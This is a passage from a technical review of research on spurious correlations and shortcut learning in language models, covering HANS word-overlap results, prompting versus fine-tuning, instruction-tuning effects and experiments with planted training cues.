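where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model then scored 82.7% on MNLI and 60.2% on HANS, so it kept most of its resistance to the shortcut at a cost of 1.6 points on ordinary items. Keeping the lower layers fixed had less consistent results.

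In this experiment, the prompted model saw no examples and the fine-tuned one saw 1,536 from MNLI, so it doesn't compare two ways of using the same examples. Mosbach and colleagues did compare prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples, using seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Each model received 16 examples, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, and chose between "Yes" and "No". The researchers repeated this with ten sets of examples. They drew the examples from MNLI, without its neutral items, and from RTE, a smaller inference dataset. They tested the models on the overlap part of HANS.

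| Size of OPT model | Fine-tuning's lead on HANS, MNLI examples (points) | Fine-tuning's lead on HANS, RTE examples (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7B | 1 | 3 |
| 6.7B | 9 | 12 |
| 13B | 8 | 11 |
| 30B | 0 | −2 |

For these figures, Mosbach and colleagues used accuracy on ordinary items to choose which version of each fine-tuned model to test. Fine-tuning was clearly better at two sizes and about equal at the largest. They also conclude that fine-tuning was better at 30 billion parameters, but this appears to come from a second analysis in which they selected models by their HANS scores. That selection uses information from the challenge set, and fine-tuning offers many saved versions to choose from. Fifty HANS items were enough to identify a version that did well on the whole set.

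On HANS, the prompted models often did little better than always giving the same answer. With MNLI examples, only the 30B model did well, and only in four of ten runs. In Pythia, another open model family, fine-tuning beat prompting by up to eight points when models of the same size were compared using RTE examples. The paraphrase results are weak evidence about either method, because only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the same answer even on ordinary items.

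Mosbach and colleagues found that more fine-tuning data improved the HANS scores of larger models but not of the smallest ones. In Utama and colleagues' experiment with RoBERTa-large, more data lowered the scores. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since RoBERTa-large has only about 350 million parameters. This is plausible, but the models also differ in design and pre-training. The two experiments also use different baselines. A model can lose some resistance to a shortcut through fine-tuning, as RoBERTa-large did, and still do as well as it would with the same examples in its prompt, because examples in a prompt can also do harm.

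Later studies found advantages for prompting on other kinds of test. Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, gave models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters tasks with a hidden pattern, such as calculations with terms that cancel out. The models were much better at finding the patterns from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning on thousands of times as many examples. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave both methods the same information, kept separate from what the models knew from pre-training. Prompting generalized more flexibly overall, though fine-tuned models could handle some reversed relations when these were part of a larger body of knowledge. Both studies show that fine-tuning can miss useful patterns, but neither used a challenge set to test whether models learn spurious correlations.

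Developers can also combine fine-tuning with examples in the prompt. Schoch and Ji found that such examples can counteract a length bias left by fine-tuning. *Contrast Matters* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on prompts that contain solved examples. When those examples closely resembled the item to be solved, the models became more inclined to copy labels from the prompt. Models fine-tuned with random examples gained little from relevant examples later. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems.

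*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned BERT and several Llama models on data with planted cues. In one dataset of restaurant and business reviews, the word "honestly" appeared in every five-star review, in no one-star review, and in a share of the other reviews that rose with the rating. A second test set reversed this pattern. The scores are macro F1, which measures how accurately and completely the model identifies each rating, averaged over all ratings.

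| Model | Same pattern as in training | Reversed pattern | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.625 | 0.314 | 0.310 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.514 | 0.472 | 0.042 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.723 | 0.161 | 0.562 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.555 | 0.456 | 0.099 |

The largest model lost the most here, but not for every cue. In most of the tests, the Llama models lost less than BERT. Their small losses are hard to interpret because Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B also scored lower than BERT when the cue was helpful. They may have learned less from the training data in general, including about the cue.

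In a newer experiment, a fine-tuned large model also followed a misleading cue. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on invented medical cases. Some cases suggested a diagnosis early on, and the suggestion was correct 70% of the time in training. On test cases with the same medical evidence, the model scored 65.8% without a suggestion and 37.0% with a wrong one. Without a score for the model before fine-tuning, it is unclear how much of this gap came from the training data, since a model may defer to suggestions anyway.

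### Newer models and step-by-step reasoning

The models in Shortcut Suite are now several generations old. Yuan and colleagues only asked for reasoning in the prompt, whereas later models are often trained to reason at length before answering. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) tested three model families, DeepSeek, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without such reasoning. Their test, CenterBench, asks who did what in sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Half of the sentences describe plausible events, and the rest have the same grammatical structure but describe implausible ones, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A model that relies on what usually happens should do worse on the implausible sentences.

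Without extended reasoning, the models answered about 80% of questions correctly for sentences with one nested clause and between 24% and 52% for sentences with six. Plausibility made little difference with one or two clauses. From three clauses on, the models did better on plausible sentences, and the average gap grew to more than nine percentage points with six. This is consistent with models relying more on plausibility as a shortcut when the grammar becomes hard to follow. In a pilot with 24 people, plausibility helped at some levels of nesting and hurt at others.

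But the plausible and implausible sentences also differ in vocabulary. One implausible sentence ends with the verbs "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared", which are rarer and more awkward together than the verbs in its plausible counterparts. These differences could explain some of the gap. On questions about the consequences of an action, the models did worse on plausible sentences, so a general preference for plausible answers doesn't explain all the results.

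Extended reasoning made the models more accurate, but in their written reasoning they still sometimes chose the plausible relation over the one in the sentence, or refused to report an implausible one. In a November 2026 test that deleted nouns from inference items, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that Grok 4.7, the only model they allowed to reason first, did not follow the pattern of the seven that answered directly. That result covers one model and 400 items per task, and neither test repeats the HANS comparison. The effect of trained reasoning on word matching therefore needs a direct test with both entailed and non-entailed pairs.

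## Correlations that depend on the task

Sun and colleagues propose that large models learn three-way links between a task, a feature and a label. If so, word overlap should make a model more likely to answer "entailment" only after the model has identified the task as natural language inference. To test this, they compared models with and without instruction tuning, and then removed parts of ChatGPT's prompts that might activate the link.

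### Models with and without tuning

Sun and colleagues drew 1,000 sentence pairs from HANS, and in half of them the first sentence entails the second. They tested three pairs of models on these. In each pair, one model had neither instruction tuning nor training on human preferences, and the other had at least one of them. They prompted the models with either an instruction alone or a prompt containing 16 solved examples, with labels as balanced as possible.

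Like Bandel and colleagues, they measured reliance on overlap as the gap between accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs. The two halves are equal in size, so a model with overall accuracy A and gap G has an accuracy of A + G/2 on entailed pairs and A − G/2 on non-entailed pairs. ChatGPT, with an overall accuracy of 72.2% and a gap of 26.27 points, therefore scored about 85% on entailed pairs and 59% on non-entailed ones. The last two columns below come from this calculation.

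| Model | Examples | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Entailed (%) | Not entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 16 | 56.7 | 1.0 | 57.2 | 56.2 |
| Alpaca-7B (tuned) | 0 | 51.3 | 32.5 | 67.5 | 35.1 |
| Alpaca-7B (tuned) | 16 | 49.6 | 40.1 | 69.7 | 29.5 |
| T5-XXL | 0 | 69.5 | none | – | – |
| T5-XXL | 16 | 50.0 | none | – | – |
| Flan-T5-XXL (tuned) | 0 | 72.6 | 54.8 | 100.0 | 45.2 |
| Flan-T5-XXL (tuned) | 16 | 75.3 | 49.3 | 100.0 | 50.7 |
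| GPT-3 davinci | 16 | 63.0 | none | – | – |
| ChatGPT (tuned) | 0 | 72.2 | 26.3 | 85.3 | 59.1 |
| ChatGPT (tuned) | 16 | 75.4 | 15.9 | 83.3 | 67.5 |

Only the tuned models had a large gap, and they had it even without examples in the prompt. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models learned the shortcut during instruction tuning or training on human preferences.

The untuned models are a weak basis for comparison. LLaMA and GPT-3 could not do the task from an instruction alone. With examples, LLaMA did only slightly better than guessing, so its small gap is not evidence that it avoided the shortcut. "None" in the table may also mean a gap in the opposite direction. T5 scored exactly 50.0% with 16 examples, as it would if it answered "no" every time.

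Some of the paired models also differ in more than tuning. GPT-3 davinci and ChatGPT come from different generations of OpenAI's models. Sun and colleagues formatted T5's inputs as in the original T5 paper, so its prompts may have differed from Flan-T5's. Even so, the T5 result without examples is the best evidence in the table. T5 scored well above chance with no bias toward "entailment". Flan-T5 was only three points more accurate overall, and it labeled every entailed sentence pair correctly but fewer than half of the others.

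### What the gap measures

Let H be the share of entailed pairs that a model labels "entailment", and F the share of non-entailed pairs that it labels the same way. The gap is

G = H − (1 − F) = H + F − 1.

On a balanced test set, the share of "entailment" answers is (H + F)/2, which equals (1 + G)/2. The gap therefore depends only on how often the model answers "entailment", which is 63% of the time for ChatGPT without examples, 66% for Alpaca and 77% for Flan-T5.

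HANS alone can't show whether a model prefers "entailment" because of word overlap or because of a general answer bias. Correcting for answer bias can separate this preference from the model's ability to distinguish entailing and non-entailing pairs, but it can't identify what causes the preference.

Alpaca illustrates the problem. Its gap was larger than ChatGPT's, although it could barely tell the entailed pairs from the others. It may simply have tended to answer "entailment", which it did for 67.5% of the entailed pairs and 64.9% of the others without examples, and for 69.7% and 70.5% with 16 examples.

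### Removing the task description and the usual labels

Every HANS pair contains the overlap, so Sun and colleagues could remove only the other two parts of the supposed link. Their full prompts described the task, for example by asking whether the sentences show entailment. Their minimal prompts contained only the two sentences and a slot for the label. The labels were either "yes" and "no" or arbitrary codes such as "A4" and "B6". Each cell below shows ChatGPT's accuracy in percent, followed by the gap in points.

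| Prompt | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, yes/no | 72.4; 20.3 | 72.9; 23.3 | 72.4; 23.1 | 72.7; 26.7 | 76.2; 24.8 |
| No description, yes/no | 70.0; 18.8 | 68.1; 29.4 | 71.0; 28.8 | 74.7; 15.0 | 77.0; 2.4 |
| No description, codes | 58.1; none | 62.4; 6.0 | 65.6; 1.6 | 69.9; 0.6 | 76.1; 0.5 |
| Description, codes | 44.7; none | 63.1; none | 69.1; 0.2 | 74.5; 1.0 | too long |

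With 64 examples and yes/no labels, dropping the description cut ChatGPT's accuracy gap between entailed and non-entailed pairs from 24.8 points to 2.4. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 75.8% on non-entailed pairs but fell from 88.6% to 78.2% on entailed pairs. ChatGPT had mainly stopped favoring "yes" and was hardly better at telling the two kinds of pairs apart.

With 8 or 16 examples, dropping the description widened the gap by about six points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model can't learn the task from so few examples, so it relies on what it learned in tuning, and that the words "yes" and "no" help it recognize which task that was. The change could also be due to chance. ChatGPT's gap with a description and 16 examples was 15.9 points in the first experiment and 23.1 in this one, so a six-point change could come from the choice of prompts or examples. The 22-point fall with 64 examples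 is harder to explain by chance.

Replacing "yes" and "no" with codes nearly removed the gap, with or without a description. The three-way account predicts this, but a simple preference for the word "yes" would also disappear once "yes" was no longer a label. The codes also reduced accuracy with few examples. The below-chance score of 44.7% probably has another cause. Sun and colleagues observed that ChatGPT sometimes still answered "yes" or "no" when the prompt combined a description with codes, and a scorer looking for codes would count those answers as wrong.

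### Mixed prompts and mixed labels

Sun and colleagues then looked for prompts that would keep the gap small with few examples. Their "mixed prompts" use codes throughout but describe the task once, in the first example, including which code stands for entailment. Their "mixed labels" omit the description and use several labels for each answer, such as "yes", "true", "A4" and "7X" for entailment. Any label from the right set counts as correct.

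They tested both methods on HANS, on 300 question pairs from PAWS and on 1,000 film reviews that contained words such as "film" or "movie". For the reviews, the gap is between positive and negative items. The table gives accuracy and the gap when the prompt contained four examples.

| Prompt | HANS | PAWS | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, usual labels | 72.4; 20.3 | 79.5; 21.7 | 87.8; 11.8 |
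| No description, codes | 52.8; none | 61.7; none | 49.9; 25.4 |
| Mixed prompts | 73.7; none | 85.3; 6.0 | 95.7; 2.1 |
| Mixed labels | 53.2; none | 62.6; none | 78.8; none |

Mixed prompts worked well with only four examples. Mixed labels needed more examples, reaching 69.0% on HANS with eight and 74.2% with 32. The gap grew when Sun and colleagues used only natural words in the label sets, and accuracy fell when they used only codes.

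Mixed prompts, which replace "yes" and "no" with codes, eliminate the gap even though they state that the question is about entailment and the sentences overlap as much as before. Recognizing the task is therefore not enough to produce the gap. If there is a three-way link, it must depend on particular answer words and not just on the idea of entailment.

The film review results again show that a gap need not indicate a shortcut. With codes instead of the usual labels and no task description, ChatGPT was right 49.9% of the time and still had a gap of 25.4 points. The three-way account predicts a small gap under these conditions. ChatGPT may have been biased toward one of the codes, or the choice of examples may have skewed its answers.

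Sun and colleagues also added a warning to the mixed prompts, telling ChatGPT to consider the meaning and not to focus on word overlap. The warning helped little, and accuracy fell when there were few examples. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), however, naming a planted sentiment cue during training reduced a model's later reliance on it.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

Sun and colleagues' explanation relies on a distinction in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) between two ways that examples in a prompt can help a model. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the kinds of inputs and labels it sees, then applies what it already knows. In task learning, it learns from the examples which inputs go with which labels.

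If a model only recognizes the task, the pairing of inputs and labels makes no difference:

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}).

Here x is the test item, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs and labels of the examples. Pan and colleagues separated the two abilities by changing the labels. Labels chosen at random from the usual words let the model recognize the task but give it no mapping to learn. When the labels are arbitrary symbols and the prompt doesn't describe the task, the model has to learn the mapping, because it has never seen those symbols paired with such inputs. Even arbitrary symbols can carry associations ("0" tended to be associated with "negative"), so the researchers randomly reassigned the symbols for every prompt.

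They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, accuracy was above chance even for models with 350 million parameters, but it improved little with larger models or more examples. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly and large models improved steadily with more examples. ChatGPT's accuracy with codes and no description follows the same pattern, rising from 58.1% with four examples to 76.1% with 64. The improvement was slower for natural language inference than for judging sentiment, which may be why Sun and colleagues needed so many examples.

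This makes it doubtful that removing the description keeps the model from recognizing the task, since pairs of sentences labeled "yes" and "no" may be enough. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found evidence for this inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They looked for attention heads (components that carry information between words) whose output translates into words describing the task, such as "opposite" when the task is to find antonyms. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt contained an instruction or only examples. With more examples, more heads became active and their output grew stronger.

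If the same is true of inference in ChatGPT, 64 examples should make the task easier to recognize than eight. Yet the gap without a description was 2.4 points with 64 examples and 29.4 with eight, so recognition alone can't explain the pattern. The examples themselves may have changed the answers, because they also came from HANS, and about half showed overlapping sentences with the label "no". Yang, Li and colleagues studied mostly simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, so extending their result to inference is a guess.

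Researchers could check this inside an open model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) used datasets including SNLI and found largely separate attention heads for recognizing a task and learning it. Recognition heads move the model's internal state toward the set of possible labels, and learning heads move it toward the correct label within that set. If removing the task description from a prompt leaves the recognition heads just as active, the model still recognizes the task. The two abilities may also interfere with each other, since *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that they compete during pre-training.

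### Did tuning teach the link?

Sun and colleagues did not examine the data used to tune their models. Any tuning collection that includes MNLI or SNLI would contain the correlation between overlap and "entailment". FlanV2, the collection behind Flan-T5, includes e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, but its inclusion doesn't show that it caused Flan-T5's gap.

Utama and colleagues' before-and-after test of RoBERTa is clearer evidence that fine-tuning on inference data can create an overlap shortcut. BERT changed in the same way in *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022). It initially scored 57.5% on entailed HANS pairs and 53.1% on non-entailed pairs. After fine-tuning on the largest of several small samples, it scored 100% and 0.1%. Its MNLI accuracy rose from 42.0% to 61.4%, so it wasn't giving every pair the same answer. But these models learned only one task, so the experiments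 don't show whether tuning on many tasks makes the shortcut depend on the task.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) show how to trace such a link to its source. They studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its tuning data. In about 250 training examples, the response rejected a false claim about an invention, such as the one in a question asking when James Watt invented the airplane. After training, Tülu 3 sometimes denied true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers trained new versions with different numbers of these examples. Removing the examples reduced the false denials, and so did adding questions with true claims.

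In another test, Murray and colleagues reformatted 1,500 logic questions to resemble Tülu 3's training tasks on data extraction, with headings such as "Context:". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, the comparison model, changed little. The format seems to have made Tülu 3 treat logic questions like data extraction. This is evidence for part of what Sun and colleagues propose, that a surface feature can be linked to a task.

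A bias that appears after tuning may come mainly from pre-training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each other's instruction data as well as their own, and repeated each combination with three random seeds. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data. They did not test overlap, but the same design could show whether Flan-T5's gap comes from its tuning data or from a pre-trained tendency that tuning brought out.

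### Separating a three-way link from answer bias

Some results still favor the three-way account. With 64 examples and yes/no labels, ChatGPT's gap was ten times as large with a task description as without one. A fixed preference for "yes" can't explain this, because the answer words and the number of examples stayed the same. The difference between T5 and Flan-T5 suggests that tuning plays a part. In Yuan and colleagues' tests of GPT-4, the same kind of added negation did far more harm in inference than in film reviews, which also fits the account.

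None of these results shows that all three parts are necessary. A model may tend to answer "yes" to a question about entailment however much the sentences overlap, which would be a link between only the task and the label. An experimenter would have to vary the task, the overlap and the label words separately to test this.

To make low-overlap items, the experimenter could replace words with synonyms. Given the premise "The judges supported the manager and the lawyers", the hypothesis "The magistrates backed the boss" follows and "The attorneys backed the boss" does not. Both hypotheses share few words with the premise. *Looking at the Overlooked* also argues for testing the whole range of overlap. Entailed and non-entailed pairs should be equally common at each level.

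The experimenter could replace the description with a different question about the same sentences, such as whether the second is longer than five words. If the description were simply deleted, the model might guess that the task is still inference. Half the correct answers should be "yes" and half "no" at each level of overlap. The table uses invented figures to show how often a model would answer "yes" under four explanations.

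| Explanation | Inference, high overlap | Inference, low overlap | Other question, high overlap | Other question, low overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General preference for "yes" | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Inference questions invite "yes" | 63% | 63% | 50% | 50% |
| Overlap invites "yes" in any task | 63% | 50% | 63% | 50% |
| Overlap invites "yes" only in inference | 63% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

HANS with an ordinary inference prompt provides only the first column, where all four explanations give the same figure.

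The last step is to repeat the test with arbitrary codes. Let r(t, o, l) be the share of "yes" answers, or of the code that stands for "yes", with task t, overlap o and label type l. The effect of overlap is

E(t, l) = r(t, high, l) − r(t, low, l),

and the three-way effect is

I = [E(inference, words) − E(other, words)] − [E(inference, codes) − E(other, codes)].

A large positive *I* would mean that overlap makes the model more likely to answer "yes" mainly when it is doing inference and the labels are the usual words. If the effect of overlap depended on the task but not on the label words, both bracketed terms would be positive and *I* would be close to zero. Wording some questions so that "no" means entailment would also separate a preference for "yes" from a preference for entailment.

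Measuring this effect requires many items. With 500 items in each of the eight combinations, the standard error is up to 2.2 points for each share and about 6.3 points for I, so an effect of less than about 12 points could be due to chance. Using the same sentence pairs with every prompt should reduce the error. Running the whole test on one model before and after tuning would measure what tuning contributes, provided any solved examples come from outside HANS.

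### Sentence patterns as cues to the subject

A model may also use a prompt's surface features to infer the task. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tied subject areas to sentence patterns and tested whether models relied on the patterns. They define a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun. A pattern is a spurious cue if it is much more common in one subject area than in the data as a whole.

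Their training set has 21,606 examples based on Wikipedia facts about places, people, organizations and creative works. Each type of fact, such as the country a place is in, has its own sentence pattern. The wording is deliberately vague, avoiding phrases like "is located in" that would reveal the subject. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on these examples and tested them with five wordings. "In-domain" prompts use the pattern that went with that type of fact in training. "Cross-domain" prompts use a pattern from another area, such as the artistic genre pattern for a question about a country. The table shows the 7B Instruct model's share of correct answers.

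| Wording | Example for a country | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Nonsense with the same pattern | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.22 | 0.27 |
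| Paraphrase with a new pattern | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between" | 0.75 | 0.63 |

With the exact training wording, accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.51 when the sentence pattern came from another subject area. Accuracy fell by about as much or more in the 1B and 13B models, so greater size did not solve the problem. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models learned to associate sentence patterns with subject areas, and that these patterns can override meaning.

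The fall shows that the models used something about the sentence to choose an answer, but it is less clear that they ignored a better cue. "Ontario is associated with" could lead to Canada, Toronto or many other answers. Because the wording was vague, the sentence pattern was the main sign of which fact the model should give in the training examples. A model that still follows the pattern when the type of fact changes is doing what it was rewarded for in training.

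The results for the other wordings also suggest that the pattern wasn't the only cue. The model got only 22% of the nonsense sentences right in-domain, even though they have the right pattern, and accuracy was still 75% with a paraphrase that has a new pattern. The antonym result is ambiguous because lacking a "detachment" from something is close to being associated with it, so the antonym wording may have kept the original meaning.

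Shaib and colleagues then tested models trained by others, using prompts from FlanV2. When they replaced words with synonyms, OLMo-2 7B scored 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain on judging the sentiment of short messages, and 0.61 and 0.46 on e-SNLI. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36 on the sentiment task. The researchers did not know which item had appeared with which prompt in training, so they counted a prompt as in-domain for an item if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as cross-domain if it did not. Some of the difference in scores comes from this sorting, because a slightly reworded version of a successful prompt will usually do better than a reworded version of a failed one, whatever the reason for the failure. The researchers also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on FlanV2. OLMo-2's tuning data are public, so it should be possible to match items to their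 training prompts directly and sort the prompts without using the model's answers.

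## Training experiments with planted correlations

In experiments with planted correlations, researchers add a cue to training data so that it accompanies one label or behavior, and train a model on that data. They then test the model on items where the cue and the intended feature point to different answers. Because they control the data, they know which correlation they planted, and they can also train a second model without the cue or make the cue less reliable and see what changes. Shaib and colleagues, for example, knew which sentence pattern went with which fact in their own synthetic training set, but had to guess for GPT-4o.

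A classifier trained to tell computer code from prose can learn the wrong rule if all the code in its training set comes with Spanish text and all the prose is in English. Detecting code and detecting Spanish both work on every training example, so only Spanish prose and English code can show which rule the model has learned. In an August 2026 study that used this pair of features, a fine-tuned model had learned to recognize the language.

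### Feature strength

The same author repeated the test with 37 features to see whether a single number per feature, its "strength", could predict which of two features a model learns. Some features describe a whole passage, such as formal or casual style and true or false claims. Others are small marks, such as the word "walnut" inserted once. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the right features. The author could build all four combinations for 663 pairs of features. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, was trained to sort the passages into categories called X and Y. It was trained on each pair in both directions (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), which gave 1,326 comparisons.

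The result of a contest between features A and B is the model's log-odds for A's answer over B's, averaged over the two combinations where they disagree. It turned out to be close to a difference between two fixed numbers:

D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B.

As with chess ratings, the difference in strength determines the odds. If A's strength exceeds B's by 3 nats, the model favors A's answer by about 20 to 1. To test the formula, the author left out one pair at a time, estimated the strengths from all the others and predicted the missing result. For fine-tuned models, the prediction was correct in 92.4% of pairs. Passage length and topic predicted the winner barely better than chance.

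Language and "leetspeak" (writing 3 for e, 0 for o and so on) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. In one contest, the model learned from emotional lies and unemotional truths. It then classified a passage about ocean tides by its unemotional tone, although every sentence was false.

Both features predict the training labels perfectly, so a difference in reliability can't explain a difference in strength. Strength is therefore close to a language-model measure of what Hermann and colleagues call availability. It isn't quite a measure of error, because the basic prompt doesn't specify which feature matters, so sorting by language is as legitimate as sorting by code.

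A single number also fails to explain some results. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones sorted by mood, but one trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones sorted by confidence. The author could not explain such reversals. When two features were similar in strength, about 40% of training runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly everything, which is an answer bias rather than a shortcut.

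### Why probes and fine-tuned models differ

The author ran the same contests with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations without changing the model. A short calculation shows what such a probe should learn. Assume that each feature shifts a passage's average activation by a fixed vector, **a** for feature A and **b** for feature B. The average activations of the two training classes then differ by **a** + **b**, and a simple probe uses that direction. An item with A's first value and B's second lies at (**a** − **b**)/2 from the midpoint, so its score is

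(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**)/2 = (‖**a**‖² − ‖**b**‖²)/2.

The probe follows whichever feature shifts the activations more. The sizes of these shifts correctly predicted which feature the probe followed in 96.5% of tests.

Fine-tuning can change how the model represents the text, so activation shifts measured beforehand predict what it learns less well. Small planted marks were much stronger in fine-tuning than their activation shifts suggested. The author suspects that a fine-tuned model learns to attend to a mark that barely affects the passage's average activation, but could not confirm this. Shifts measured just before the model answers had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the strengths measured in fine-tuning, compared with 0.63 for shifts averaged over the passage.

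Exaggerating the weaker feature, for instance by making every sentence an outrageous lie, moved fine-tuned models toward it by 3.7 nats on average but moved probes by only 0.22 nats. It reversed the outcome of 58% of the closest fine-tuning contests and one of the 663 probe contests.

### Naming the intended feature

Some prompts included an instruction to use one feature, such as classifying a passage by how many specific figures it contains and ignoring everything else. Compared with a neutral prompt of the same form, these instructions moved fine-tuned models toward the named feature in most conditions, including most of those where the models had favored a competing feature. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the instruction worked even when the named feature was lying. The results of probes that averaged over the passage barely changed, so the instruction changed the model's answer with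 little effect on how it represented the passage.

Counterexamples also helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. Marty and colleagues' shortest-description theory implies something similar. In the earlier example, the learner switched to the intended rule after about 175 counterexamples with a 95% cue and about 124 with a 99% cue, although the second dataset was more than three times as large.

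After training on three of the four combinations, the model classified the fourth by the intended feature in 69% of feature pairs. It consistently failed to do so when the other feature was more than about 12.7 nats stronger. Most of the failures involved lying and other safety-related behaviors.

The author gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being correct but thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. AI tools carried out most of the experiments, and the author did not review the code in detail. The author worries most about the generated passages. The rankings from fine-tuning four other models correlated with the original ranking at 0.82 to 0.92, so the result doesn't depend on one model, but a flaw in the passages could affect every model in the same way.

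### Supervised and preference training

In the feature-strength study, training on demonstrations and training on preferences picked up the same feature when one was clearly stronger. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared these methods on longer tasks. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce good responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, with the loss

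−ln σ(β[ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where π is the model's probability for a response, π₀ is its probability before training, σ is the logistic function and β sets the scale. If a cue occurs only in preferred responses, making the cue more likely reduces this loss whether or not the responses become more accurate. A third method, KTO, needs only a mark of good or bad for each response.

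The researchers planted nine patterns in training data for mathematics, questions about documents and instructions with constraints. They tested each pattern in 10% and in 90% of the data. Using three Llama models and three training methods, they trained 162 models in total. The table gives average accuracy in percent, first with the pattern in 10% of the data and then in 90%.

| Planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
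|---|---|---|---|
| Math: answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8; 64.3 | 78.7; 77.9 | 80.0; 75.1 |
| Math: certain common words | 55.1; 56.7 | 77.5; 78.1 | 80.2; 80.7 |
| Documents: a keyword | 46.6; 46.9 | 30.5; 30.7 | 31.1; 30.6 |
| Documents: a date | 39.9; 42.3 | 31.1; 30.2 | 30.4; 31.7 |
| Documents: answer late in the passage | 43.9; 32.0 | 30.5; 30.1 | 30.2; 29.0 |
| Documents: "no answer" is preferred | 46.5; 10.8 | 30.9; 28.4 | 30.7; 20.0 |
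| Instructions: three-word vocabulary | 38.5; 32.9 | 40.1; 37.1 | 38.4; 39.9 |

Increasing the amount of the planted pattern often did not reduce accuracy, and supervised training on the restricted answers gained 10.5 points. One reason is that many of these cues are compatible with a correct answer. For example, a solution can include the word "number" and still be right. To restrict the answers to 1–5, the researchers added steps to some problems, such as dividing the result by 20, so a model still had to work through the problem or guess. The tests used a wider range of ordinary questions rather than items on which the cue pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could have learned the cue without losing accuracy. The comparison also starts at 10%, so a cue that had already reduced accuracy as much as it was going to at that level would look harmless.

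The largest drop came from training models to reply "no answer", which lowered supervised models' scores from 46.5% to 10.8%, but this is closer to an answer bias than to a shortcut.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference training is more robust for mathematics and that supervised training is better for documents. However, supervised training could also change the model more, since it made three passes through the data while DPO made one, and its learning rate was nearly seven times as high. DPO's scores on document questions stayed between 28% and 31% for all four patterns, which is consistent with training having changed the models little. Preference training may therefore seem robust partly because it was milder.

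### Guesses that look like remembered facts

A planted cue can also make it hard to tell whether a model is recalling a fact or guessing. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small models on descriptions of half of these people, then tested methods for detecting hallucinations (false or invented statements that a model presents as fact). Some measure the model's uncertainty about its words, and one uses a linear probe.

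Several detectors worked well at ρ = 0, when surnames carried no information, but most performed poorly at ρ = 0.9. The researchers also trained models to reply "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar people. As ρ rose, the models gave this reply less often and recalled less about familiar people. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

If the surname rule usually holds for unfamiliar people too, a well-calibrated model should be fairly confident in a guess based on the surname. But the detectors can no longer distinguish a fact the model remembers from an inference it would make just as confidently if the person were an exception to the rule.

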